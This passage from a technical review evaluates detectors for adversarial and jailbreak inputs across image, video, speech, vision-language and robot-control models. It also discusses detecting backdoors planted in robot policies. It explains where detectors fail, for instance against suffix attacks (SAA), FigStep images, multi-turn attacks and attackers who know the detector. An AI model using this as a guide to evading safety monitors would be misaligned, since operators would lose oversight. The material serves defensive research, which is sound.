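| Wide-ResNet | Wavelet | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.703 |
| ResNet34 | A4D | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.956 |
| ResNet34 | Wavelet | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.705 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | A4D | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.982 |
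| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Wavelet | 0.941 | 0.873 | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.704 |

CLIP adds little against FGSM, since the simple noise estimate does as well or better. It helps much more against Square Attack, and it detects some Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images that the noise estimate can't distinguish from clean ones. Krakover and colleagues attribute A4D's weakness against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to changes that follow the image's edges, which makes them look less like noise. Both attacks also search for very small changes, which could explain the weakness too, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

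A4D can be placed in front of a new image classifier without refitting, but it isn't strictly "zero-shot", because the researchers picked its phrases by hand according to how well they worked on validation images. "A noisy image" was useless, although it means almost the same as "An image with noise". The researchers also used attacked images to choose how to combine the phrases. For DeiT-Small, the results used for that choice are identical to those in the main comparison, so the main figures for that model don't come from a separate test. The effect on the figures is probably small, since simply averaging the phrases gave a mean AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.925 for the chosen method.

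*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on the responses of CLIP-style models to clean and PGD-attacked images. It reports that the detector remains effective against four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack.

### Earlier versions of the same model

No encoder like CLIP exists for many kinds of data. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, get around this by using earlier versions of the target itself. Their detector, TRAIT, needs the copies of the model saved after each pass through the training data. For a new input x, it measures how much each saved copy disagrees with the final model:

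$$\ell_k(x) = \mathrm{Loss}\big(f_k(x), f_K(x)\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1$$

Here $f_k$ is the model after pass k, and $f_K$ is the final model. Gao and colleagues call the resulting series a "temporal imprint". A small network compresses it to a short list of numbers, and a Fourier transform converts that list to frequencies. Another network, trained only on ordinary inputs, then flags the result if it is unusual.

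TRAIT uses outputs instead of hidden layers. It requires only a loss that compares two outputs, so it also works when the target model predicts a number rather than a class.

| Task | Attacks caught at a 1% FPR setting |
|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10) | 96.3–99.8% |
| Recognising spoken digits | over 97% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | over 97% |
| Transcribing speech | 95.7% |
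| Forecasting temperature | 95.5–96.5% |
| Estimating age from a photograph | at least 96% |

This is an unusually wide range of tasks for one method, although the abstract's claim of more than 97% in every case is wrong. The transcription result is for SMACK, an attack that changes the rhythm and intonation of speech. The table shows that the method works across targets, but TRAIT has to be fitted again for each one.

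The explanation for these results is less convincing. Against BIM on CIFAR-10, removing the Fourier transform cut the detection rate from 97.9% to 43.2%. Gao and colleagues justify the transform by comparing the series of losses to a signal that changes over time. But they apply it after compression, when the numbers may no longer be in time order. A Fourier transform also adds no information, so the improvement may come from discarding part of its output or from making the last network easier to fit.

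They also tested an attacker who had all the saved copies and tried to make an altered image's losses match those of the original. Only 3.3% of these attacks fooled the classifier under the strictest setting, and TRAIT caught 95% of those. This is weak evidence of robustness because the attack was based on FGSM and tried to match the original's losses, when losses that look ordinary would be enough.

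### The price of a second model

TRAIT's reported added delay is 28.5% of the target's running time, assuming that all the saved earlier versions of the target run in parallel. One pass through the VGG16 target takes 0.47 milliseconds, so running its 104 earlier versions one after another would take about 49 milliseconds. Keeping only the first ten versions of a ResNet18 lowered detection by about 2.4 points at the 1% setting and cut storage by about 90%. Someone who downloads only a finished model doesn't have the earlier versions that TRAIT needs.

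The overhead of an outside encoder varies more. A4D takes 0.009 seconds per image, and VLAD processes 78 to 290 video frames a second, depending on the graphics card. BEYOND adds 20.6 million parameters, about 12 times as many as the ResNet-110 it protects on CIFAR-10, and encodes 51 images for each one it checks. MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image. Generating images in 10 steps instead of 50 reduces that to 1.2 seconds but loses some accuracy.

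An encoder also has to suit the data. BEYOND used encoders trained on the same datasets as the classifiers they checked, so a new kind of image could require training a new encoder. CLIP covers a much wider range of images, but it can't process malware files or temperature series. Detection also depends on how the encoder was trained. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, BEYOND's AUROC was 0.983 with MoCo v3 and 0.893 with DeepCluster v2, which learns to match images to the centres of clusters instead of to their own altered copies.

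A second model may also share the target's weaknesses. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack that also fools CLIP could get past VLAD. This can happen even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, because attacks made for one network often work on others. The problem is greatest when the two models share parts. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both read images with a CLIP encoder, so an attack on either has to work through the same kind of network that MirrorCheck uses to check images. This may partly explain why MirrorCheck was less accurate on these two models, although they were also tested with a different attack.

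An attacker who knows about the second model can include it in the search from the start, which weakens BEYOND considerably at larger budgets. Keeping the choice of encoder secret gives limited protection, since most of these detectors use models that anyone can download.

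## Hidden-state detection in language and vision-language models

A model that writes free text has no predicted class, so MirrorCheck has to generate an image from the model's description before it can compare anything. A detector can avoid this step by using the language model's hidden layers. Before the model writes the first word of its reply, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each input token at every layer.

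Vision-language models process pictures much as they process text. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe in *SALLIE* how such a model encodes an image, projects the result into the space of its text tokens, and processes both kinds of token together. Each hidden state draws on the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole input. The same calculation can therefore score a typed question, a picture or both. However, when Azov and colleagues plotted the last token's hidden states for three models, text and images fell in different regions, so a threshold that suits text may not suit pictures.

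### Altered images and forbidden requests

Some detectors for these models look for slightly altered images, as in the earlier experiments, and others look for prompts written to elicit forbidden behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page, and meant to override the instructions of whoever runs the system.

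A harmful prompt may not be unusual in any measurable way. "How do I sharpen a knife?" and "How do I get a knife past airport security?" are both ordinary English, so their perplexity gives no basis for flagging either. Some image attacks also contain no hidden perturbation to find. FigStep, for example, puts the forbidden request into a picture as printed text. An attacker can also pair a harmful request with a photograph perturbed to make the model comply.

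This difference limits which methods can work. Outlier tests on multimodal embeddings can catch an image that an attack has pushed away from ordinary ones, but the embedding of a well-written harmful request may be close to those of ordinary requests. Layer Regression also has nothing obvious to detect in such a request, since the model's early and late layers can represent its meaning consistently.

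### Sparse features of attacked images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for perturbed images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state h as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned pattern, or feature, and a is its strength. In SAEgis the list has 32,768 features, of which only 64 are active for any one token. A hidden state usually mixes many properties across all its numbers, and limiting the active features encourages the network to separate them. The researchers trained the autoencoders on 500,000 samples to reconstruct hidden states in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, which they left unchanged. This training needs no attacked images, but the next stage does:

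1. Give the model clean and attacked images with the prompt "Describe this image." For each feature, multiply its highest strength at any image token by log(1 + n), where n is the number of image tokens at which it is active.
2. Subtract the feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest difference.
3. For a new image, count how many of these 256 features are active at each image token, and average the counts over the tokens.
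4. Flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images for an FPR of 2%.

If an image had four tokens with 3, 5, 4 and 0 of the chosen features active, its detection score would be 3. The best version averages the scores from the first block of the image encoder, a later block, and the projection into the language model.

The researchers tested SAEgis against three attacks on two sets of general images and one set of medical images. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. They compared SAEgis with a "dense" baseline, which takes the ordinary hidden states at the same three places and measures how similar they are to the clean and attacked averages. They also compared it with PIP, which classifies the model's attention patterns when it answers an irrelevant question. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of flagged images that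 are attacks (precision), and a perfect score is 100. The false positive rates below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | F1, same dataset | FPR, same dataset | F1, new dataset | Attacks caught, new dataset | FPR, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | 97.3 | 2% | 94.4 | 96% | 8% |
| Dense baseline | 98.0 | 2% | 82.2 | 99.9% | 47% |
| PIP | 95.0 | 2% | 79.4 | 70% | 2% |

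Sparse features bring no advantage on familiar data. On a new dataset, the dense baseline still catches nearly every attack but flags almost half of the clean images. A defender with some clean images from the new dataset could reset the threshold, and the comparison doesn't show how much of SAEgis's lead would remain. SAEgis has a milder version of this problem, since its false positive rate reached 22%, against a target of 2%, when the researchers chose its features and threshold on medical images and tested it on general ones.

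SAEgis also worked against new attacks, but only when it used the early layers. The researchers chose features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on a newer one, M-Attack. On one general-image dataset, the projection layer alone caught 35% of attacks, the first block of the image encoder caught 91%, and all three locations together caught 99%. The researchers suggest that different attacks leave similar traces in fine textures and edges but shift the image's overall meaning in different ways. Results on a third attack, FOA-Attack, were almost the same, but they add little evidence because FOA-Attack activates nearly the same features as M-Attack. None of the tests changed both the attack and the dataset.

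The results for SAEgis are stronger than the explanation of why it works. The researchers propose that the autoencoder learns the patterns of clean images and that attacked images deviate from them. If so, it should reconstruct attacked images less accurately, but they found a negligible difference in reconstruction error. The detector therefore depends on attacked examples to identify the useful features. It used 100 of them, and with only 10 its F1 was about 80 in one test. The researchers also chose the layers and the number of features using FOA-Attack on one of the dataset pairs in the main comparison, so the results for that pair may be slightly optimistic.

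### Distance to harmless and harmful examples

Without harmful examples, a detector for forbidden requests can only measure how much an input differs from the harmless ones it has stored. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns to reconstruct features of harmless inputs, performs worse when harmless inputs are unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.91 when the harmless inputs were like those it had trained on. Adding harmless medical images and text-only instructions lowered it to 0.71. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for harmful ones and 0.166 for the medical images, so JailDAM rated the medical images as slightly more suspicious than attacks.

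Representational contrastive scoring compares each input with harmful examples as well. To choose the layers, Hua and colleagues measured how cleanly each one separated harmless prompts from harmful prompts with almost the same wording, such as how to snipe a bargain on a shopping site and how to snipe a person there. The middle layers separated them best, specifically layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and 20 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

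A small network then compresses the last token's hidden state to 256 numbers. Its training pulls examples from the same dataset together, separates different datasets, and pushes the harmless and harmful averages apart. Two scores use the compressed state z:

$$s_{\mathrm{MCD}} = \min_{d \in \text{harmless}} D_M(z, d) - \min_{d \in \text{harmful}} D_M(z, d)$$

$$s_{\mathrm{KCD}} = \lVert z - z^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)} \rVert$$

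MCD uses the Mahalanobis distance, $D_M$, to each training dataset, with datasets in place of an image classifier's classes. KCD uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless and 50th-nearest harmful examples.

Suppose a medical question is 1.2 from its 50th-nearest harmless example and 1.3 from its 50th-nearest harmful one. Its KCD score is the first distance minus the second, or −0.1. A jailbreak that is 1.2 from the harmless examples but 0.5 from the harmful ones scores 0.7. A detector that used only the harmless examples would give both inputs the same score, 1.2. However, a new kind of attack that is about equally far from both groups would get a KCD score close to the medical question's.

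Hua and colleagues trained the detectors on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful inputs, some text-only and some with images. The test inputs came from different sources, except that JailbreakV-28K supplied some attacks for both training and testing. Its test attacks were of a different type, FigStep, from the ones used in training. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

| Target model and layer | Score | AUROC | Attacks caught | FPR |
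|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, layer 16 | KCD | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| LLaVA, layer 16 | MCD | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | KCD | 0.961 | 96% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | MCD | 0.981 | 98% | 24% |

These detection rates on new attacks are high, but so are the false positive rates. Hua and colleagues reply that an operator could choose a stricter threshold to bring the false positive rate below 1%, and that the high AUROC indicates the detector would still catch most attacks. A high AUROC can't establish that, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

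Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one lowered KCD's AUROC at LLaVA's layer 16 from 0.977 to 0.727, presumably because most tokens in a harmful request are harmless. Both detection scores also failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns of conversation. Adding only 5 to 10 such conversations to the training data greatly improved detection, but someone has to find and label those first attacks.

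### Votes from neighbours at many layers

SALLIE, by Azov and colleagues, dispenses with the learned compression and combines several layers. It covers jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text or images. At each layer l in a chosen range, it finds the k stored examples whose last-token hidden states are most similar to the new input's, and takes the share that are harmful. The detection score is the average over the range 𝓛:

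$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{harmful neighbours at layer } l}{k}$$

If an input has five neighbours at each of three layers, and 5, 4 and 3 of them are harmful, its score is the average fraction of harmful neighbours, (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. The method resembles deep nearest neighbours, but it labels neighbours "harmless" or "harmful" instead of by class, so it doesn't need a predicted label.

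The stored examples are about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 harmful inputs. In the full version, Azov and colleagues chose the layers, k and the threshold separately for each model and for text and images, allowing an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data. The best layers for Gemma-3-4B were 0 to 16 for text and 17 to 33 for images, while those for Phi-3.5-vision were 0 to 15 for text and 8 to 15 for images. A simpler version used shared settings chosen on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 and adjusted only the threshold for each model.

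| Target model and input | Attacks caught, full version | FPR, full version | Attacks caught, threshold only | FPR, threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 77% | 6.0% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3, images | 71% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 66% | 0.5% | 58% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 100% | 10.7% | 98% | 0% |
| Gemma-4, text | not tested | not tested | 67% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4, images | not tested | not tested | 96% | 0.7% |

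The Gemma-4 results are encouraging because Azov and colleagues didn't use that model to choose the shared settings. On SmolVLM2, a smaller model, the full version caught only 40% of text attacks and 28% of image attacks.

The actual false-positive rate (FPR) was as much as 100 times the limit. One likely reason is that the validation data were narrow. Nearly all the harmless text came from a benchmark of exam questions, and all the harmless images came from one dataset. For images on Phi-3.5, the full version had a much higher FPR than the simpler one and caught only slightly more attacks, so the extra tuning may have overfitted the validation data.

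Average results can also obscure a complete failure on one set of attacks. On Gemma-3, the full version caught 99% of the prompt injections in one set of images but missed all 140 in another, called Astra. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens caught 76% of the Astra images, so Gemma-3's hidden states contained usable evidence of the attack. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught every image in both sets.

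Not all of these tests use unseen attacks. The text injections came from the same source as some of the training data, though the examples were different. The visual jailbreaks came from FigStep, and the training images included 6,000 from JailbreakV-28K, which contains FigStep attacks. The Astra images are a cleaner test because no training image used their layout.

Azov and colleagues gave KCD the same stored examples and the same 0.1% limit. On Phi-3.5, KCD had a higher F1 than SALLIE, 0.91 against 0.87, but it wrongly flagged 32% of ordinary text on average. Its results also varied a lot between training runs. On Gemma-3, its F1 for text was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs and 0.32 in the third. KCD's high AUROC in the original experiments evidently did not guarantee a usable threshold on other data.

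### Attack, topic or novelty

A detector can score well on a test set by learning which datasets the harmful prompts came from. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but accuracy fell below 45% on other collections of harmful prompts, and below 2% in several cases. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, so the hidden states may have added little.

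Further tests showed that the probes had learned to detect phrasing and vocabulary more than harm. The researchers made harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions, and the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. Rewording these harmless requests removed most of the false positives. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

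Other hidden-state detectors may not do the same. Hua and colleagues chose their layers using closely matched prompts, and their test data included safe questions with alarming words. But their compression network also learns to tell datasets apart, which could encourage the same shortcut. The choice of layer may matter too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that an early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866, but scored only 0.643 when separating harmful from harmless prompts. A middle-layer probe scored 0.933 on harmful prompts.

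Other detectors respond to novelty. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents MTK, which needs no jailbreaks for training, though it does store 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their distance from the new one and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless prompts:

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

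Here $m_j$ is the number of harmful prompts closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. With k = 3, r is 3 if these counts are 0, 1 and 2, and r is 2 if they are all 0. MTK flags prompts for which r changes unusually from layer to layer.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK and three other detectors that use a model's internal values against twelve kinds of jailbreak. MTK did badly on SAA, which adds a specially chosen suffix to a request. On Llama-3, its AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but at a 5% FPR setting it caught 0.2% of the attacks. In a larger set of 850 different requests, it caught 97% of the plain harmful requests but 0.7% of them with the suffix added. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful neighbours in the ranking than ordinary prompts did, so by this measure the attack looked less harmful than ordinary text. A perplexity filter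 that scored short windows caught every SAA prompt on Llama-3 at a 1% setting, but it caught an average of only 16% across all twelve kinds of attack.

Changing the stored examples can improve detection of one attack but weaken detection of others. Replacing 200 of the harmful prompts with SAA-style ones raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven attacks from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and reduced the average for the other attacks from 47% to under 10%.

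MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users when its threshold was set for a 5% FPR on a curated collection of instructions. After the researchers reset the thresholds for a 1% FPR on real users' prompts, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model. An attacker who knows about the detectors, unlike the attackers in these tests, can weaken hidden-state detection further.

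The need for labelled examples is therefore a real drawback. Layer Regression and Recovery Testing fit their networks on ordinary inputs alone, but SAEgis needs attacked images, and SALLIE and representational contrastive scoring need harmful prompts that resemble the attacks they will face. Asking a language model whether a prompt is harmful requires no such examples. Wang and colleagues found that the same kinds of model whose hidden states the probes had failed on were at least 96% accurate when asked directly. In Azov and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-Mini caught 87% of attacks this way and flagged almost no ordinary inputs, while SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught 80% with an FPR of about 5%. But asking a model means waiting for it to write an answer, whereas SALLIE needs only one pass through the target model and a search of the stored examples.

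## What carries over between data types, tasks and models

A company that protects an image classifier with Layer Regression, which predicts a late layer from earlier ones, may face three separate questions about what carries over. Would the same method work if a new detector were fitted to a speech recogniser? Would the existing detector still work if the company replaced the classifier? Would the old threshold still hold if customers started sending darker or noisier photographs? A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others.

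### The recipe on video and speech

Mumcu and Yilmaz refitted Layer Regression for two models that name the action in a video, the transformer MViT and the convolutional network X3D. The videos came from Kinetics-400, which covers 400 kinds of human action. The two attacks were PGD-v, a version of PGD for video, and Flick, which makes the colours flicker. The comparison includes VLAD, which checks the classifier's output against CLIP's, and two older defences, AdvIT and Shuffle. AdvIT builds substitute frames from the motion in the video and checks whether the output stays the same, and Shuffle reorders the frames. The figures are AUROCs.

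| Detector | MViT, PGD-v | MViT, Flick | X3D, PGD-v | X3D, Flick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Shuffle | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| VLAD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Layer Regression | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Layer Regression clearly works on video, but its lead over VLAD is small, and VLAD does better in one of the four cases. VLAD also needs no fitting, but it does need class names and a second model, which Layer Regression does not.

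The speech test is stronger evidence of generality because the target model, the speech recogniser wav2vec, outputs a transcript rather than a class. Mumcu and Yilmaz fitted the detector on 2,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, and tested it on 500 more. The detector used only 800 values from a single layer and reached an AUROC of 0.99.

One pair of clips shows why a detector for speech can't just look for bad transcripts. An attacked clip had a word error rate of 0.4 and a detection score of 1.6. A clean clip had a higher word error rate, 0.5, but a score of only 0.13, and the recogniser's layers were consistent with each other. A defender couldn't have used the word error rate in any case, because computing it requires the correct transcript. This is only one pair, which the researchers picked as an illustration.

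The 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested only the single-step FGSM attack, and they don't report its perturbation budget, how much a transcript had to change for an attack to count as successful, or any other detector's result on the same clips. Someone attacking a voice assistant would probably want it to hear a particular command, which usually takes a long search for a small change to the audio. On images, several detectors that caught FGSM missed attacks of that kind.

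The method also needed a new choice of layers for each model. Mumcu and Yilmaz used three layers for MViT, six for the convolutional video model X3D and one for wav2vec. But they name a different convolutional network, CSN, when describing the six layers, so it isn't clear which layers produced the X3D results.

### Robot control

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. It has no predicted label to check, and many different movements may be right. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden-layer detector on one such model, π0.5, in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. The attacker places a small patch in the camera image, with a pattern computed to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones.

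The detector is a linear probe that averages the hidden states over the input tokens at layer 5 of the language model inside π0.5. A weighted sum of the averaged values gives the probability that a patch is present. The researchers set the threshold on separate data to keep the FPR below 2%. When the patch appeared three times in a run, the probe caught 81.76% of the appearances at an FPR of 0.39%. When it appeared ten times, the probe caught 84.91% at an FPR of 0.71%.

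Those false positive rates are per control step, and a run has many steps. If a run had 100 steps and the errors were independent, an FPR of 0.71% would cause at least one false alarm in about half of all runs. The probe learned from attacked examples with one patch per target model, so it may have learned to recognise that patch. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work.

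A service can refuse a suspicious photograph, but a robot arm in the middle of a task still has to act. Horiba and colleagues responded to each detection by weakening an internal feature that tends to be active when the patch is present. When the patch appeared ten times per run, this raised the share of completed tasks from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% when there was no attack. On a second model, SmolVLA, the defence lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 41.4% to 36.6%. False positives are a likely cause, since the defence acts only when the probe detects a patch, but with 500 runs per setting the drop could also be due to chance.

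### Moving a fitted detector to a new network

The values in a hidden layer have no fixed meaning. Suppose a layer has two units, the first responding to edges and the second to colour. Swapping the units, along with the weights that connect them to the rest of the network, leaves every prediction unchanged. But a detector that flags inputs when the first value exceeds 3 would then measure colour instead of edges. Separately trained networks differ in this way and in much more complicated ways, even if they have the same architecture. If the architectures differ, the layers may also differ in size.

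Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to keep part of a detector when the classifier changes. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the outputs of four stages of the old classifier and average each channel over the image. A small projection network turns each result into a list of 128 numbers, called a node.
2. Link the four nodes according to how similar they are, pass information along the links twice, and let another small network compute the probability that the image is adversarial. This detector learns from clean images and PGD attacks.
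3. When a new classifier arrives, freeze everything after the projections and train new projections for the new classifier's layers.
4. Run each image through both classifiers, and use the old one's node to correct the new one's:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i([v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}}])\big)$$

Here $R_i$ is a small network that learns the correction for stage i along with the projections. Tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so each number in a node changes by at most 0.1. Only the corrected nodes go into the frozen part of the detector.

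The experiments switch the classifier from ResNet18 to ResNet34, from ResNet34 to ResNet18, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2. The attackers all knew about the detector and used FGSM, PGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD and a Carlini-Wagner-style attack, each with an added term that rewarded a low detection score. The L∞ limit on perturbations was 8/255. The table compares GraphRectify with a detector of the same design trained from scratch on the new classifier, using different shares of the available training data. It gives AUROCs averaged over the model changes and attacks.

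| Data used | CIFAR-10, afresh | CIFAR-10, GraphRectify | STL-10, afresh | STL-10, GraphRectify | SVHN, afresh | SVHN, GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

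Overall, GraphRectify scored 0.877 and training afresh scored 0.840. GraphRectify's lead was largest when the model changed to MobileNetV2, at 0.850 against 0.781, while both scored 0.836 against FGSM. Although GraphRectify is meant to save data, training afresh did better on average with 1% of the data. On STL-10, training afresh was also better at 5% and about equal at 10%.

The amount of training explains some of this pattern. Both detectors trained on at most 20 batches of 128 images per pass, and they made only five passes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. One percent of the STL-10 training images is 91, less than one batch, so each detector presumably had five updates in total. A detector given all 42,000 CIFAR-10 training images could use at most 12,800 of them, which may be why training from scratch didn't improve with more data. An operator with 42,000 images would train for longer, and the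 comparison doesn't show whether GraphRectify would still do better in that case.

Keeping the old detector's frozen part didn't help by itself. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained new projections but left out the corrections, the AUROC was 0.819, lower than for training afresh. Keeping the corrections but replacing the old classifier's nodes with zeros also gave 0.819. The benefit appeared only when the old classifier ran on every image alongside the new one. GraphRectify therefore seems more like a detector that uses a second model than one that has been transferred to a new model. The experiments don't include a detector trained afresh on the hidden layers of both classifiers, which would have been a useful comparison.

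The attacks on GraphRectify may also have been weaker than those on the versions without it. During training, the researchers "detach" the old classifier's nodes so that training can't alter the old model. In common software, this also blocks gradients from those nodes back to the image. If the attack code kept that setting, the attacks ignored how each change to the image affected the old classifier. The paper doesn't say whether the attacks restored the gradients.

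Applying the old detector to the new classifier without adaptation gave an AUROC of 0.299. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a sign that the two models' representations don't match, which is surely true, but a mismatch alone would more naturally give about 0.5. The attackers were also lowering the detection score, which would leave attacked images ranked below clean ones even if the score carried no information about attacks. For MobileNetV2, direct reuse had to rely on random projections wherever the layer sizes differed, so its AUROC of 0.141 shows little about what the old detector had learned.

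At a fixed threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for training from scratch. Neither result is impressive, and the experiments don't include a detection rate at a chosen FPR. They also cover only convolutional networks. The method requires both classifiers to perform the same task, so it can't move a detector from images to speech.

### Keeping the threshold when the data change

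A threshold can fail even if the model and the detector stay the same. Yun and colleagues first checked their threshold under ideal conditions. They fitted the combined Recovery and Logit Testing detector on CIFAR-10 training images and split the 10,000 test images randomly in half. They used one half to set a threshold for a 5% FPR and the other to check it. The detector flagged 279 of the 5,000 images in the second half, an FPR of 5.58%. The 95% confidence interval, 4.98% to 6.25%, includes the 5% target, so the threshold worked about as intended.

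The false positive rate varies more when the calibration set is smaller. With 100 images, it averaged 5.25% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and it exceeded 8% in the worst 5% of trials. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was a quarter of a percentage point.

They then altered the ordinary images without attacking them. The table shows the FPR at the old threshold and at a new threshold set on images altered the same way.

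| Change to ordinary images | FPR, old threshold | FPR, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |

Changes in brightness and contrast hardly affect the detector, but it flags most pixelated photographs as attacks. If one image in ten were pixelated and the rest were ordinary, the overall FPR would rise from 5% to about 12%. In a separate test that kept only noisy images whose predicted label hadn't changed, the FPR rose from 4.46% with noise of up to 8/255 to 17.51% with noise of up to 32/255.

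The return to between 4.50% and 5.36% doesn't show that the detector still catches attacks, because the new threshold is by definition the score that about 5% of the altered images exceed. Almost any detector, even a useless one, would pass that test. An operator needs to know how many attacks still exceed the new threshold, but Yun and colleagues don't report detection rates after recalibration. For pixelated images, the new threshold has to be high enough to let through most of the images that the old one flagged, so it will probably also let through some attacks that the old one caught.

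A related analysis of 12 combinations of dataset and network gives some idea of how calibration affects detection. It doesn't test the working detector, because it replaces the recovery score with the largest growth in an attack's effect between layers. Calibrating on randomly cropped images alone gave a 96% detection rate but flagged 27% of harmlessly flipped images and 22% of noisy ones. Calibrating on noisy images alone gave an 80% detection rate and flagged 66% of crops. Pooling crops, flips and noise brought the false positive rate for each close to 5%, with 88% of attacks detected. The calibration set therefore has to include every common kind of ordinary input, though covering more kinds can lower the detection rate.

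The nearest thing to a success without recalibration comes from robots. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a particular object in view. One of its two scores resembles Layer Regression, but for neighbouring layers. With $H_\ell$ for the hidden states at layer ℓ, a small network predicts the scaled change

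$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

from $H_\ell$ alone, where $\sigma_\ell$ is the typical size of the change at that layer. The score is the average error over the tokens with the largest errors. The other score measures how unusual the input tokens are, and either one can raise an alarm.

The researchers fitted the detector on normal runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the remaining tasks. Against three kinds of backdoor, it caught 100%, 83.43% and 73.6% of triggered runs and wrongly flagged 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of normal ones. These rates are for whole runs, so the low false alarm rates are more impressive than they would be per step. For two of the backdoors, the input score caught more triggered runs on the tasks used for fitting, while the layer-to-layer score caught more on new tasks. This is some evidence that the relation between layers depends less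 on the task than the input values do.

However, a backdoor differs from an ordinary adversarial input because the attacker has changed the model itself. Training the model to react to a trigger may leave a much clearer trace than a patch computed for an unaltered model. *TMT* also chooses which pair of layers to monitor using a triggered run it has already detected on a familiar task.

### What "universal" has been shown to mean

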